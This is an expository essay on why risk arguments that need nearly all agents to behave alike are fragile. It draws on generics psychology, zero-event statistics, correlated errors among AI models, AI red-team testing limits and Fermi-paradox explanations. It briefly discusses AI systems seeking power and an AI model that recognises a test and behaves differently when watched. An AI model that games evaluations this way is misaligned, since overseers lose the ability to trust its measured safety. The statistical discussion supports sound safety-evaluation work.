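# Why risk arguments that need nearly all agents to behave alike are fragile

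## Claims about all agents, most agents and at least one agent

Many arguments about large risks start from a claim about how a group of agents behaves. An *agent* is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, firm, state, alien civilization or AI system. Some of these arguments work only if almost every agent in the group does the same thing, so a few exceptions can be enough to make them fail. Others need only one agent to act in a certain way, and what the rest do hardly matters.

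Arguments of this sort appear among the explanations for why astronomers have found no sign of another civilization in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars. Some hold that civilizations exist but stay at home, or destroy themselves before they can leave. Such an explanation seems to work only if every civilization that could otherwise have spread far enough for humans to notice behaves this way.

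Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. People who worry about advanced AI use it to argue that capable AI systems will seek power almost regardless of their goals. This argument seems to require that nearly every capable AI system seek power.

Firms or states that compete to build a technology may *race*, meaning that they develop it faster than they think safe because competitors may get there first. The conclusion that nobody will slow down seems to require every serious competitor to race.

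### Four quantities

Take a thousand agents and some behaviour X. It is easy to run four claims together:

- All agents do X: every one of the thousand.
- Almost all agents do X: all but a tiny share, where the speaker still has to say how tiny.
- More than half of agents do X: at least 501.
- At least one agent does X: possibly only one.

Each claim implies the ones below it and none of the ones above. An agent that does not behave as a claim describes is an *exception* to it. A single exception refutes the first claim but not the other three. One example is enough to prove the last claim, but refuting it requires checking all thousand agents.

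Claims about all or almost all agents are *near-universal claims*, and claims about at least one agent are *at-least-one claims*. A claim about more than half of agents differs greatly from both. If 501 of 1,000 agents do X, 499 do not, so a good case that *most* civilizations would stay at home leaves room for a very large number that would not. Even "almost all" can leave many exceptions when the population is large. With one exception per thousand, a million agents would include a thousand exceptions.

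### Sentences that leave the number out

People often don't state which of the four they mean. They write "civilizations expand" or "AIs seek power" without saying how many do. Linguists call such sentences *generics*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Adam Lerner point out that if someone asks how many ravens are black, you can reply "all", "some" or "most", but "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question.

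No fixed share of a group makes a generic true. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although more than 80% of books are. They accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female. Philosophers have proposed rules for these cases, but the simple ones fail. If a generic described the normal members of a kind, "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would be false, since a normal mosquito doesn't. If it meant "more than half", "bees are sterile" would be true, because most bees are sterile workers.

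Leslie thinks generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which responds to content as well as to numbers. On her account, people generalize readily when a property is dangerous, because someone who is slow to generalize about man-eating tigers may be killed. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, offers a less dramatic account. A swimmer can stay out of the water because a shark attack would be so bad, while knowing that one is very unlikely and without exaggerating how many sharks attack people.

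The sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease" can support two quite different arguments. A hiker who hears it and checks their legs afterwards is being sensible, even if only 1% of ticks carry the disease, because the advice holds as long as some do. A hiker who finds a tick and concludes that *this* tick is a carrier has read the sentence as a claim about nearly all ticks, and at that rate will be wrong about 99 times in 100. "AIs seek power" can likewise be read as a warning that some systems will seek power, or as a prediction about whichever system somebody happens to build.

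When people know nothing else about a group, they mostly take a generic statement about it to mean "nearly all". The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues, reviewed by Neufeld and colleagues. One set of participants learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of an invented animal, the lorch, had purple feathers, and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. Another set saw only the sentence and estimated the percentage. The first set accepted the sentence at an average level of about 69%, while the second set's estimates averaged about 96%. With "most lorches" the two figures were nearly the same, 77% and 78%. The usual summary is that people accept generics on weak evidence and then reason as if they meant "nearly all".

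The second half of that summary is better supported than the first. The 69% is an average over every level a person accepted, so it is a poor guide to the *least* that person would accept. Someone who called "at least one lorch has purple feathers" true at all five levels would score 50%, even though a single lorch is enough to make it true. In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal avoided this problem by asking people directly for the minimum percentage. They found a gap of around ten percentage points between the minimum and the estimate for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" as well. For generics, the gap was not statistically significant for plain properties such as red feathers, but it was when the feathers were "deadly". People gave much higher percentages for generics than for "most" on both questions.

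*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger problem for the "thin evidence" half. In the study, 175 students saw how many members of a fictional alien group had some feature, then rated how justifiable the matching generic was, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.40 when about three quarters of the group had the feature, −0.16 at half and −1.31 at a quarter. Danger made only a small difference, and only near the halfway point. Each student saw all the levels, which may have made them more attentive to the numbers than people usually are. Still, people seem fairly careful about generics when they can see the numbers, and readers of "civilizations expand" have no numbers to look at.

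*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read generics about people more cautiously than generics about animals, using invented groups of both in four studies with 665 participants. The gap was about as large for people as for animals. In a separate check, participants who were told only that three members of a group shared a property expected human groups to be more varied than animal ones, but participants who read a generic gave similar estimates for both. This is a problem for arguments about risk, where the dispute is often about *heterogeneity*, meaning differences between agents in goals, abilities, circumstances or behaviour.

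Some exceptions are also easier to overlook than others. Simmons and Gelman (2025), in *The role of exceptions in children's and adults' judgments about generic statements*, showed people six members of an invented species and asked whether, for example, "Wugs have blue horns" was true. People were less willing to agree when the exceptions had red horns than when they had no horns. If this carries over to behaviour, which nobody seems to have checked, people will give less weight to an AI system that simply doesn't seek power than to one that does something conspicuous instead.

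Writers and readers can also disagree about how many cases the same sentence covers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how broadly various research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. For conclusions in generic form ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), psychologists gave ratings about a third of a point lower than laypeople, and biomedical researchers about half a point lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. Two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave higher ratings than laypeople. So when a specialist writes a generic with exceptions in mind, most readers will probably assume fewer exceptions.

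### How much an exception matters

When a claim about agents doesn't say how many of them it covers, whether the omission matters depends on what the argument is for. Suppose two hundred people pass a slab of wet cement, and 199 keep off but one walks across it. The slab will have footprints even though "passers-by keep off wet cement" was true of 99.5% of them.

A boycott can succeed despite more exceptions. Suppose a shop has 1,000 regular customers and needs 300 of them to cover its costs. If 299 customers break the boycott, the shop still loses money, but if 300 do, it covers its costs and the boycott fails.

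Pollution has no natural threshold, because each source makes the air a little worse and no single one decides the outcome. If a thousand households agree to stop burning coal but ten carry on, the air contains ten households' worth of smoke. If four hundred carry on, it contains forty times as much. There is a cut-off only if somebody sets one, such as a legal limit on smoke.

The *tolerance* of an argument is the largest share of exceptions at which its conclusion still follows. For "passers-by keep off, so the slab will set smooth", the tolerance is zero. For "customers are staying away, so the shop will lose money", it is 299 in a thousand, or just under 30%. For the coal agreement, it depends on what counts as clean air. If the legal limit allows the smoke of four hundred households, the tolerance is 40%. Tolerance depends on the conclusion as well as on the claim about behaviour. The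 boycott argument would have a tolerance of zero if its conclusion were that no regular customer will enter the shop.

Counting exceptions assumes that they all have the same effect, and often they don't. If one of a shop's thousand customers is a hotel that buys a third of the stock, that customer alone may keep the shop open. When agents differ a lot in what they can do, we should weigh exceptions by their share of the total effect.

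In the cement case, a pessimistic neighbour predicts that someone will spoil the slab. This prediction needs only one careless walker and holds even if the other 199 people behave perfectly, so its tolerance is 99.5%. The more varied the passers-by, the more likely they are to include someone distracted or a child who likes footprints, so variety supports the neighbour's prediction and undermines the owner's expectation of a smooth slab. Differences between agents therefore weaken an argument about risk when it relies on a near-universal claim, and tend to strengthen it when one agent is enough to cause the harm.

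An argument is *fragile* if a small change in the share of exceptions reverses its conclusion. The owner's argument is fragile because half a percent is enough to reverse it. The boycott argument is fragile if 295 customers have already broken the boycott, but sturdy if only fifty have. An argument that tolerates many exceptions can therefore still be fragile if the actual share is close to the limit. The typical fragile argument rests on a near-universal claim, which leaves room for almost no exceptions. How much room it leaves depends on the number of agents and on the chance, written *p*, that any given agent is an exception.

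A fragile argument may still have a true conclusion. A slab of wet cement may set smooth because the owner fenced it off, because the night was quiet, or because everyone who came past was careful. Pointing out that a single walker would have ruined it shows that "people generally keep off wet cement" was a poor reason for confidence, but gives no reason to expect footprints. Likewise, every civilization may stay at home, but anyone relying on that needs evidence about the rare civilization that might not, because evidence about the typical one isn't enough.

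## How many exceptions a claim can survive, and what evidence can rule them out

Suppose each of the two hundred people who pass the wet cement has a 1% chance of walking across it. The chance that the first two both keep off is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and each additional person multiplies that chance by 0.99. After two hundred people it is about 13%, so the slab will probably have footprints.

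If each of N agents independently has the same chance p of being an exception, the chance of no exceptions is (1 − p)^N. An argument that tolerates no exceptions needs this chance to be high. For it to be at least 95%, p can be no more than about 0.05/N.

| Number of agents | Chance of no exception if p is 0.1% | Largest p that leaves a 95% chance of no exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.5%, or 1 in 195 |
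| 1,000 | 37% | 0.005%, or 1 in 19,500 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.000005%, or 1 in 19.5 million |

Someone who says that "almost all" of a million agents stay at home, and concludes that none will leave, therefore needs fewer than one agent in 19 million to be the kind that leaves, which is stricter than what almost anyone means by "almost all".

The formula assumes that p is the same for every agent. If agents differ, we have to multiply their separate chances of not being an exception, and the result is lower than the formula gives for the same average p. If 999 agents would never be exceptions and one certainly would, the average p is 0.1%. The formula then gives a 37% chance of no exceptions, but the true chance is zero. Even an accurately measured average exception rate can therefore make a claim about a varied population seem more likely to hold than it is.

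A conclusion that tolerates even a few exceptions can hold at a much higher p. With a thousand agents, tolerating one exception allows p to be about seven times higher than tolerating none, and tolerating ten allows a p of about 0.6%. A larger population weakens a conclusion that tolerates no exceptions, but it can strengthen one that tolerates a fixed share of them, if that share is comfortably above p. Suppose each of the shop's regular customers has a 25% chance of breaking the boycott, and the shop needs 30% of them to cover its costs. If it has ten regulars, there is a 47% chance that three or more break the boycott, which makes the boycott fail. If it has a thousand, the chance that 300 or more do so is well under 0.1%, because the actual share in a large group rarely strays far from 25%.

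When an agent can become an exception more than once, N has to count opportunities rather than agents. Ten firms that decide every year whether to release something dangerous will make a thousand decisions in a century. If each decision carries an independent 0.5% chance of release, the chance that nobody releases it is about 95% in the first year but under 1% over the century. A firm that settles its policy permanently makes one decision instead of a hundred, so counting every year separately sometimes overstates the risk. But firms change owners and states change governments, and each change reopens the question to some extent. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, in which an action that any one agent can take alone tends to happen too often. For alien civilizations, N is unknown.

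### What a clean record can show

Nobody observes p directly. People usually have a record of n agents with no exceptions, which is evidence against large values of p because a large p would probably have produced an exception. The usual convention is to reject any p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. If the cases are independent, the upper 95% limit on p is therefore the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the result is known as the *rule of three*.

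The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than thirty patients. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, a substance that makes the inside of the body show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule puts the upper limit for the new agent at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old rate, so the record is too short to show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one.

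Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 test prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. Kaur also calculates that a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing the 520-prompt test by luck. That chance rises to 59% if the true rate is 0.1%, and to 95% if it is 0.01%. A clean result on a test of this size is therefore good evidence against a common fault, but almost no evidence against the rare faults that a zero-tolerance argument has to rule out.

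For the claim about a million agents, 3/n has to fall to 0.000005%, which takes about 58 million independent cases without an exception. For any large population, observation alone needs about 58 such cases per agent. Checking all million agents would be less work, if they all existed and could all be found.

This standard is demanding because it assumes the worst p that the record leaves open and then also requires a 95% chance of no exception. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine such limits. A gentler calculation, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) trace to the French mathematician Laplace in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, treats every value of p as equally likely at the start. After n clean cases, the chance that the next N are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). For a million agents, a 95% chance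 requires about 19 million clean cases, and a 50% chance requires about a million.

Critics of a near-universal claim can also misuse the rule of three. After a thousand cases without an exception, p could be as high as 0.3%, but that is an upper limit, not an estimate, so it doesn't imply that a million agents will include 3,000 exceptions. Winkler and colleagues faced this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Treating 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. They instead combined the record with what medical experts already knew about such tests, which gave a lower false-alarm rate and a 5.3% chance. The supposedly cautious figure had understated her risk by a factor of almost three.

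### When one cause acts on every agent

Someone defending a near-universal claim can object that the agents aren't independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that something stops every agent in a population from doing X. If nothing does, each agent does X with probability 10%. Without knowing which is the case, we should give any one agent a 1% chance of doing X. If we put p = 1% into the formula for a thousand independent agents, the chance that none does X is about 0.004%, or 1 in 23,000. The right answer is 90%, because that is the chance that the obstacle exists and stops them all.

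Beliefs about p are usually more complicated than that. Statisticians often represent them with a *beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, but it gives a 50% chance that p is below 0.006% and an 18% chance that p is above 1%. If all the agents share this one unknown p, the chance of no exception is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution, which equals B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. For a thousand agents, it is about 63%.

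The expected number of exceptions is ten whether p is fixed at 1% or follows this curve. With p fixed, the actual number is usually between five and fifteen. With the curve, it is zero 63% of the time and averages about 27 the rest of the time. Averaging over any distribution for a shared p, not just a beta distribution, gives a chance of no exceptions at least as high as the formula gives for the mean. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports this averaging. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, he proved that anyone who thinks the order of the cases makes no difference, in a sequence that could go on indefinitely, must reason as if there were one unknown p with a distribution over it.

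Known differences between agents make it less likely that a claim has no exceptions, while uncertainty about something they all share makes it more likely. Each independent agent gives the claim another chance to fail. But if a common cause governs the agents, most of the uncertainty is about whether that cause is present, and if it is, the thousandth agent adds hardly any risk of an exception. For example, heavy rain can keep all two hundred pedestrians indoors, so multiplying their separate chances of staying home would underestimate the chance of an empty street.

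Reliability engineers face the same problem when they need at least one component to work. A power plant has two pumps so that cooling continues if one breaks. If each pump fails on 1% of occasions, independently, both fail on 0.01%. But suppose one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room or a faulty part from the same supplier. Both then fail on about 0.11% of occasions, eleven times as often. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. A common cause undermines the claim that at least one pump will work for the same reason that it supports near-universal claims, which is that it makes members of a group behave alike.

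The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the components at risk of common-cause failure as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. That list applies fairly well to agents. Two AI systems from one developer, or two states with the same rival, warrant the same suspicion of common-cause failure as two pumps from one factory. The NRC also notes that uncertain modelling can overestimate the potential for such failures. Similarity is a reason to look for a common cause, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

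How strongly a clean record supports a claim of no exceptions depends heavily on whether we took a common cause seriously beforehand. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan imagined that 100 cases had been examined and found clean, with 1,000 still to come. Laplace's method gives about a 9% chance that the rest are all clean. De Morgan thought this was correct reasoning from the count alone, but noticed that hardly anyone would believe it, because people usually have other reasons to expect uniformity. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane included such reasons in the calculation by giving "there are no exceptions" its own starting probability. If that probability is one half, 100 clean cases raise it to about 99%, and the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is also about 99%. For a million further agents, Laplace's method gives a 0.01% chance that all are clean, while Haldane's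 still gives 99%.

The evidence is identical in the two calculations, so the whole difference comes from the starting assumption. A sceptic who began by giving "there are no exceptions" a chance of 1 in 1,000 would have reached only about 9% after the same 100 cases. Starting at one half therefore needs a justification. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) reconstructs Haldane's own example, from plant breeding, in which he had a reason for a high starting probability. Two genes picked at random in a certain primrose lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, and genes on different chromosomes recombine in exactly half of the offspring. Haldane therefore gave a recombination rate of exactly 50% a probability of 11/12 before counting any seedlings. Seedling counts could still lower that probability. If 160 seedlings out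 of 400 showed a new combination, it would fall to 2.8%.

### Why many cases can count as few

The rule of three applies to independent cases, and a thousand observations may contain very few of those. If a thousand copies of a program with no randomness receive the same input, they will all do the same thing, so they count as one case. Copies in different situations provide more evidence, because the situation may affect what they do, but they still provide little information about an agent built differently.

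A standard formula treats k correlated cases as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between them. All k cases count in full if r is 0, and they count as one case if r is 1. For values in between, the equivalent number stays below 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, any number of cases counts as fewer than ten independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more similar models could never raise this number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51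 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

Other studies found much the same. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got between 2.0 and 2.2 effective votes from 32 models. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) counted as about 2.6 independent judges, with an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones.

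*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, adding the newest and most accurate systems to a sample may provide less independent evidence than adding some unusual, less accurate ones.

These results concern wrong answers to questions. Two models that misread the same sentence might still behave differently when given the chance to seek power, so the figure of about two can't be assumed to hold for behaviour. The result also depends on the measure used. Li, Yu and Li's 32 models were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 independent human judgments on an index of how varied their errors were. Kaur cautions that the formula is only a rough guide for setting an upper limit on how common an unobserved event could be. Even so, the results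 show that a thousand tested instances may amount to a small sample.

Similarity also reduces the number of independent chances for an exception. If a claim covers a million copies of one system, a modest sample of copies in varied situations may be adequate, because the population is as uniform as the sample. The evidence is weaker when the sample is more uniform than the population, for example when somebody tests one company's models and draws a conclusion about every capable AI system anyone will ever build.

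### Agents that the sample leaves out

Even a large sample of independent cases supports conclusions only about the population it came from. In an extreme case described by Kaur, all the harm happens in one type of situation, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test that finds no harm then puts no limit on harm in real use, unless there is other reason to think the two are alike. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 questions from real users, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary users, though, and the test prompts may be more like what attackers write.

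An exception can also be of a kind that nobody has seen before. Biologists face this problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a species not yet in their sample. The classic estimate, by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of the sample made up of species seen exactly once. If 20 of the 1,000 birds in a survey are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 2%. Many such species in a sample suggest that many others are still missing from it.

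*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to tell developers when they can stop testing. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A zero-tolerance argument about a thousand agents would need that chance to be about 2,000 times smaller.

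That guarantee also depends on the test cases coming from the same population as later use, or differing from it in a known and limited way. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases would carry no information about future ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small tests to very large deployments, likewise relies on past queries being representative of future ones. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), omitting a rare kind of input from the test set biases forecasts towards underestimating risk.

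The agents most likely to be exceptions are often the hardest to sample. Some avoid observation because they are doing something others would stop. Some don't exist yet, like the firms of the 2040s. Others behave differently when watched, and Kaur notes that an AI model that recognises a test may apply a single policy throughout the test. Ten thousand prompts may then show only how the model behaves when it detects a test, which makes them closer to one observation than to ten thousand.

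### When a mechanism can replace a sample

A mechanism that applies to every case can support a near-universal claim that no feasible sample could. For example, we are confident that no traveller has outrun light because the same physical limit applies to all of them, so we don't need to survey a million travellers to check. Such mechanisms usually take one of a few forms.

Physical limits are the most dependable evidence for ruling out exceptions, provided that they make the exception impossible. If it would only take an enormous amount of energy, somebody may be willing to use that much. Logical constraints are equally firm but tend to cover less than people want. For example, at most one firm can hold more than half of a market, whatever the firms are like, but that doesn't rule out some of them trying.

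Selection removes agents that behave in a certain way. Firms that sell below cost go bankrupt, so even without auditing the survivors, we can expect most of them to charge enough to cover their costs. But selection takes time, especially when an agent has savings or a generous patron, and exceptions remain until it has worked. That delay doesn't matter for predicting what most firms will look like in ten years, but it defeats the argument if one exception can do the damage in an afternoon.

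Enforcement works when somebody watches the agents and stops or punishes the exceptions. The owner's fence around the cement is a simple example. Enforcement can make a varied population behave alike, but the uncertainty is then about the enforcer, who is also an agent and may be asleep, bribed or overruled.

Asking about three sorts of agent that a typical sample may lack helps show whether a proposed mechanism covers a whole population or only its typical members. For example, someone might claim that nobody speeds on a certain road, and the explanation could be a speed camera or a traffic jam that fills every lane.

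*Does the mechanism affect agents with other goals?* A speed camera slows drivers by threatening a fine. It doesn't slow a driver who is fleeing the police or who doesn't expect to be alive when the fine arrives, though a traffic jam would slow both. A mechanism that works by making something unattractive affects only agents who dislike the consequence, so an argument that relies on one usually assumes, without saying so, that everyone wants similar things.

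*Does the mechanism affect agents who know about it?* Drivers who know where a speed camera is can brake for a hundred metres and then speed up again, but a traffic jam holds up the drivers in it even if they know about it. Other mechanisms, such as warning signs, have the opposite weakness and affect only agents who know about them. Explanations that rely on everyone making the same mistake are particularly weak here, because an agent who reads the explanation may stop making the mistake.

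*Does the constraint reach agents who can pay to avoid it?* A rich driver can treat the fine as a toll. Someone with a helicopter can avoid the jam too, but that person is no longer driving on the road, so the original claim survives. The answer depends on the budget of the agent with the most resources and the strongest motive, who may be very far from the average in a large and varied population.

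A mechanism that fails one of these tests can still be useful because it may greatly reduce p. Suppose that 1% of a million agents would be exceptions if nothing stopped them, and that a mechanism stops 99.9% of those, each independently of the others. That would be an excellent record for almost any law or safety device, but it still leaves ten exceptions on average, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. The mechanism would be enough for an argument that tolerates a hundred exceptions, but almost certainly not for one that tolerates none.

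If a working mechanism would stop every agent, the chance of no exception in a large population is about equal to the chance that the mechanism exists and works. To be 95% confident that a million agents include no exception, we then need to be about 95% sure of the mechanism, which is far more realistic than observing 58 million cases without an exception. Seeing a few determined people try to climb the fence and fail would add a lot to the case for it, while observing more agents who never wanted to cross the slab would add little.

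Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical AI test in which a campaign by skilled attackers would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Ready-made prompts might draw a harmful response from a dangerous model one time in 1,000 and from an acceptable model half as often. A tester would then need about 4,400 of these prompts, with no harmful responses, to lower the odds by the same factor. The campaign's advantage depends on knowing that the attackers would usually succeed against a dangerous model, so they first have to show that they can break a model known to be dangerous.

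## Explaining the absence of aliens by how civilizations behave

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everyone?" Civilizations have had about ten billion years to arise in the Milky Way, and one that learned to travel between stars could have crossed the Galaxy many times by now. Yet nobody has found a trace of an alien civilization. According to *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* (Shkurko, 2024), more than half of the known explanations concern the intentions, behaviour or social development of alien civilizations.

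### Hart's argument

Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, turned Fermi's question into an argument that humanity is probably alone in the Galaxy. It has four premises:

1. No aliens live on Earth now. Hart calls this "Fact A".
2. An advanced civilization could travel between stars.
3. A civilization that set out more than about two million years ago would have reached us by now.
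4. If there were many such civilizations, at least one would have come and stayed.

Hart defends the second premise with simple engineering estimates. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to Sirius takes 88 years, which travellers could survive by hibernating, by living much longer than we do, or by raising children on the way. A ship powered by nuclear fusion would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach that speed and then stop.

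For the third premise, Hart imagines a species that settles the hundred nearest stars, whose colonies then send out their own expeditions. Without pauses between trips, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. So if aliens exist but haven't had time to reach us, the first species to travel between stars must have appeared within about the last two million years. The Galaxy is about 5,000 times that old, so Hart thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for humanity to follow so soon.

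Only the fourth premise is about behaviour, and most rival explanations attack it. Perhaps advanced civilizations prefer spiritual contemplation to travel, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart calls these explanations "sociological" and makes the same objection to all of them. A love of contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet around Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, and their descendants might feel differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, their temperament wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. The explanation has to hold for every species, at all times after it becomes able to travel. Hart adds that one that worked 90% of the time would not be enough.

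### The monocultural fallacy

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) call the error that Hart identified the "monocultural fallacy". The fallacy is to take an explanation that could be true of one culture and apply it to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history. They also warn against treating one species as one culture. Europeans as a whole had little interest in crossing the Atlantic before the fifteenth century, but small groups crossed it anyway. Interstellar distances would make uniformity even harder to maintain, because a government can't control colonies when its orders take longer than a lifetime to arrive.

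The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that a civilization can spread even if only a few of its members want to. On Earth, a few individuals of one species can fill a new habitat with their descendants even if all other life is uninterested. When imperial China gave up exploration for a time, its competitors explored instead. Hanson therefore expects some of our descendants to settle other stars even if most are content to stay at home, provided that society remains competitive enough for its members to hold different views and act on them. He thinks the majority would need something like a strong world government to stop them.

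Suppose ten civilizations can travel between stars, and each has a 1% chance of turning expansionist in each of 100 periods. Any one of them has a 37% chance of staying at home throughout. Together they have a thousand opportunities to turn expansionist, so the chance that all ten stay at home is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

This result depends on treating the periods as independent. If each civilization instead had a permanent character, with a 1% chance of being expansionist, there would be a 90% chance that all ten stay at home. But assuming permanent characters helps little if there are many civilizations. Hart mentions that optimists might expect 10,000 alien civilizations. For there to be a 95% chance that all of them stay at home, each one's chance of being expansionist would have to be below one in 195,000.

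Shkurko, who approaches the question from the social sciences, agrees that motives almost certainly vary both between and within civilizations, but thinks this variety matters less when a project needs most of the population to cooperate. A varied population practically guarantees that somebody will do what one individual can do alone, but a single enthusiast can't complete a collective project. Settling other stars may also require planning over centuries or millennia, whereas modern institutions plan a few decades ahead at most.

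This limits Hanson's argument, because the number of possible exceptions depends on who can launch a ship. If any rich eccentric can, each civilization contributes millions of possible exceptions, but if a launch takes a lasting majority, it contributes only one. Which case applies depends largely on the cost of a launch, which technology may reduce. The difficulties Shkurko describes also have to apply everywhere to explain an empty sky, and Shkurko does not think they convincingly solve the puzzle.

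### Perhaps there are only a few civilizations

The easiest way to defend a behavioural explanation is to assume there are fewer civilizations for it to cover. Wright and colleagues reply that this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which is what Hart concluded.

They are mostly right, though "rare" can mean several things. If the Galaxy held ten civilizations whose character never changed, humanity would not be alone, and a shared dislike of travel could well explain why none of the ten came here. Hart accepts that one or two civilizations may have destroyed themselves, and that our descendants might meet a few that never chose to travel, but he finds it implausible that all 10,000 did the same thing. So behaviour can explain the silence of a handful of civilizations, but something else must first explain why there are so few, and accepting that means largely giving up the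 idea of a crowded Galaxy.

### Perhaps the expander never reached us

Another reply is that someone did expand but would not have reached Earth. In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled colonization as diffusion, driven outwards by population growth. According to Wright and colleagues, Newman and Sagan found that a civilization with no population growth could take around ten billion years to cross the Galaxy, about as long as the Galaxy has existed.

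That result allows slow expanders to exist unseen, but a single fast one would still break the explanation. Wright and colleagues also think Newman and Sagan misjudged the slow ones by treating the stars as fixed. In their own deliberately pessimistic calculation, ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, roughly as fast as our interplanetary probes, and never improve. Each ship can travel at most 33 light-years, and each settled system launches one every 10,000 years. But the stars drift past one another at similar speeds, so about ten new ones come within range every 100,000 years. Colonies therefore spread like one gas mixing into another, and they fill the Galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. This doesn't require population pressure, since colonists might leave for any reason, and a few ships could hardly relieve an overcrowded planet.

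However, this calculation also makes a near-universal claim, that every colony launches ships. Geoffrey Landis questioned that kind of assumption in a 1998 model based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid flows through a porous material. In the model, some colonies start new ones and others never do. If too few keep going, expansion stops after a limited number of colonies. Even when it continues, colonies that have stopped can block those that haven't, leaving empty regions thousands of light-years across. Earth could be in one of those regions.

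Percolation can explain an empty neighbourhood even if some colonies are expansionist, whereas Hart's opponents usually need there to be none. Suppose each colony has five unsettled stars within range and settles either all of them or none. If 15% of colonies expand, each colony founds 0.75 others on average, and the chain of settlement dies out after an average of four colonies, counting the first. Above 20%, each colony founds more than one other on average, and the expansion may never end.

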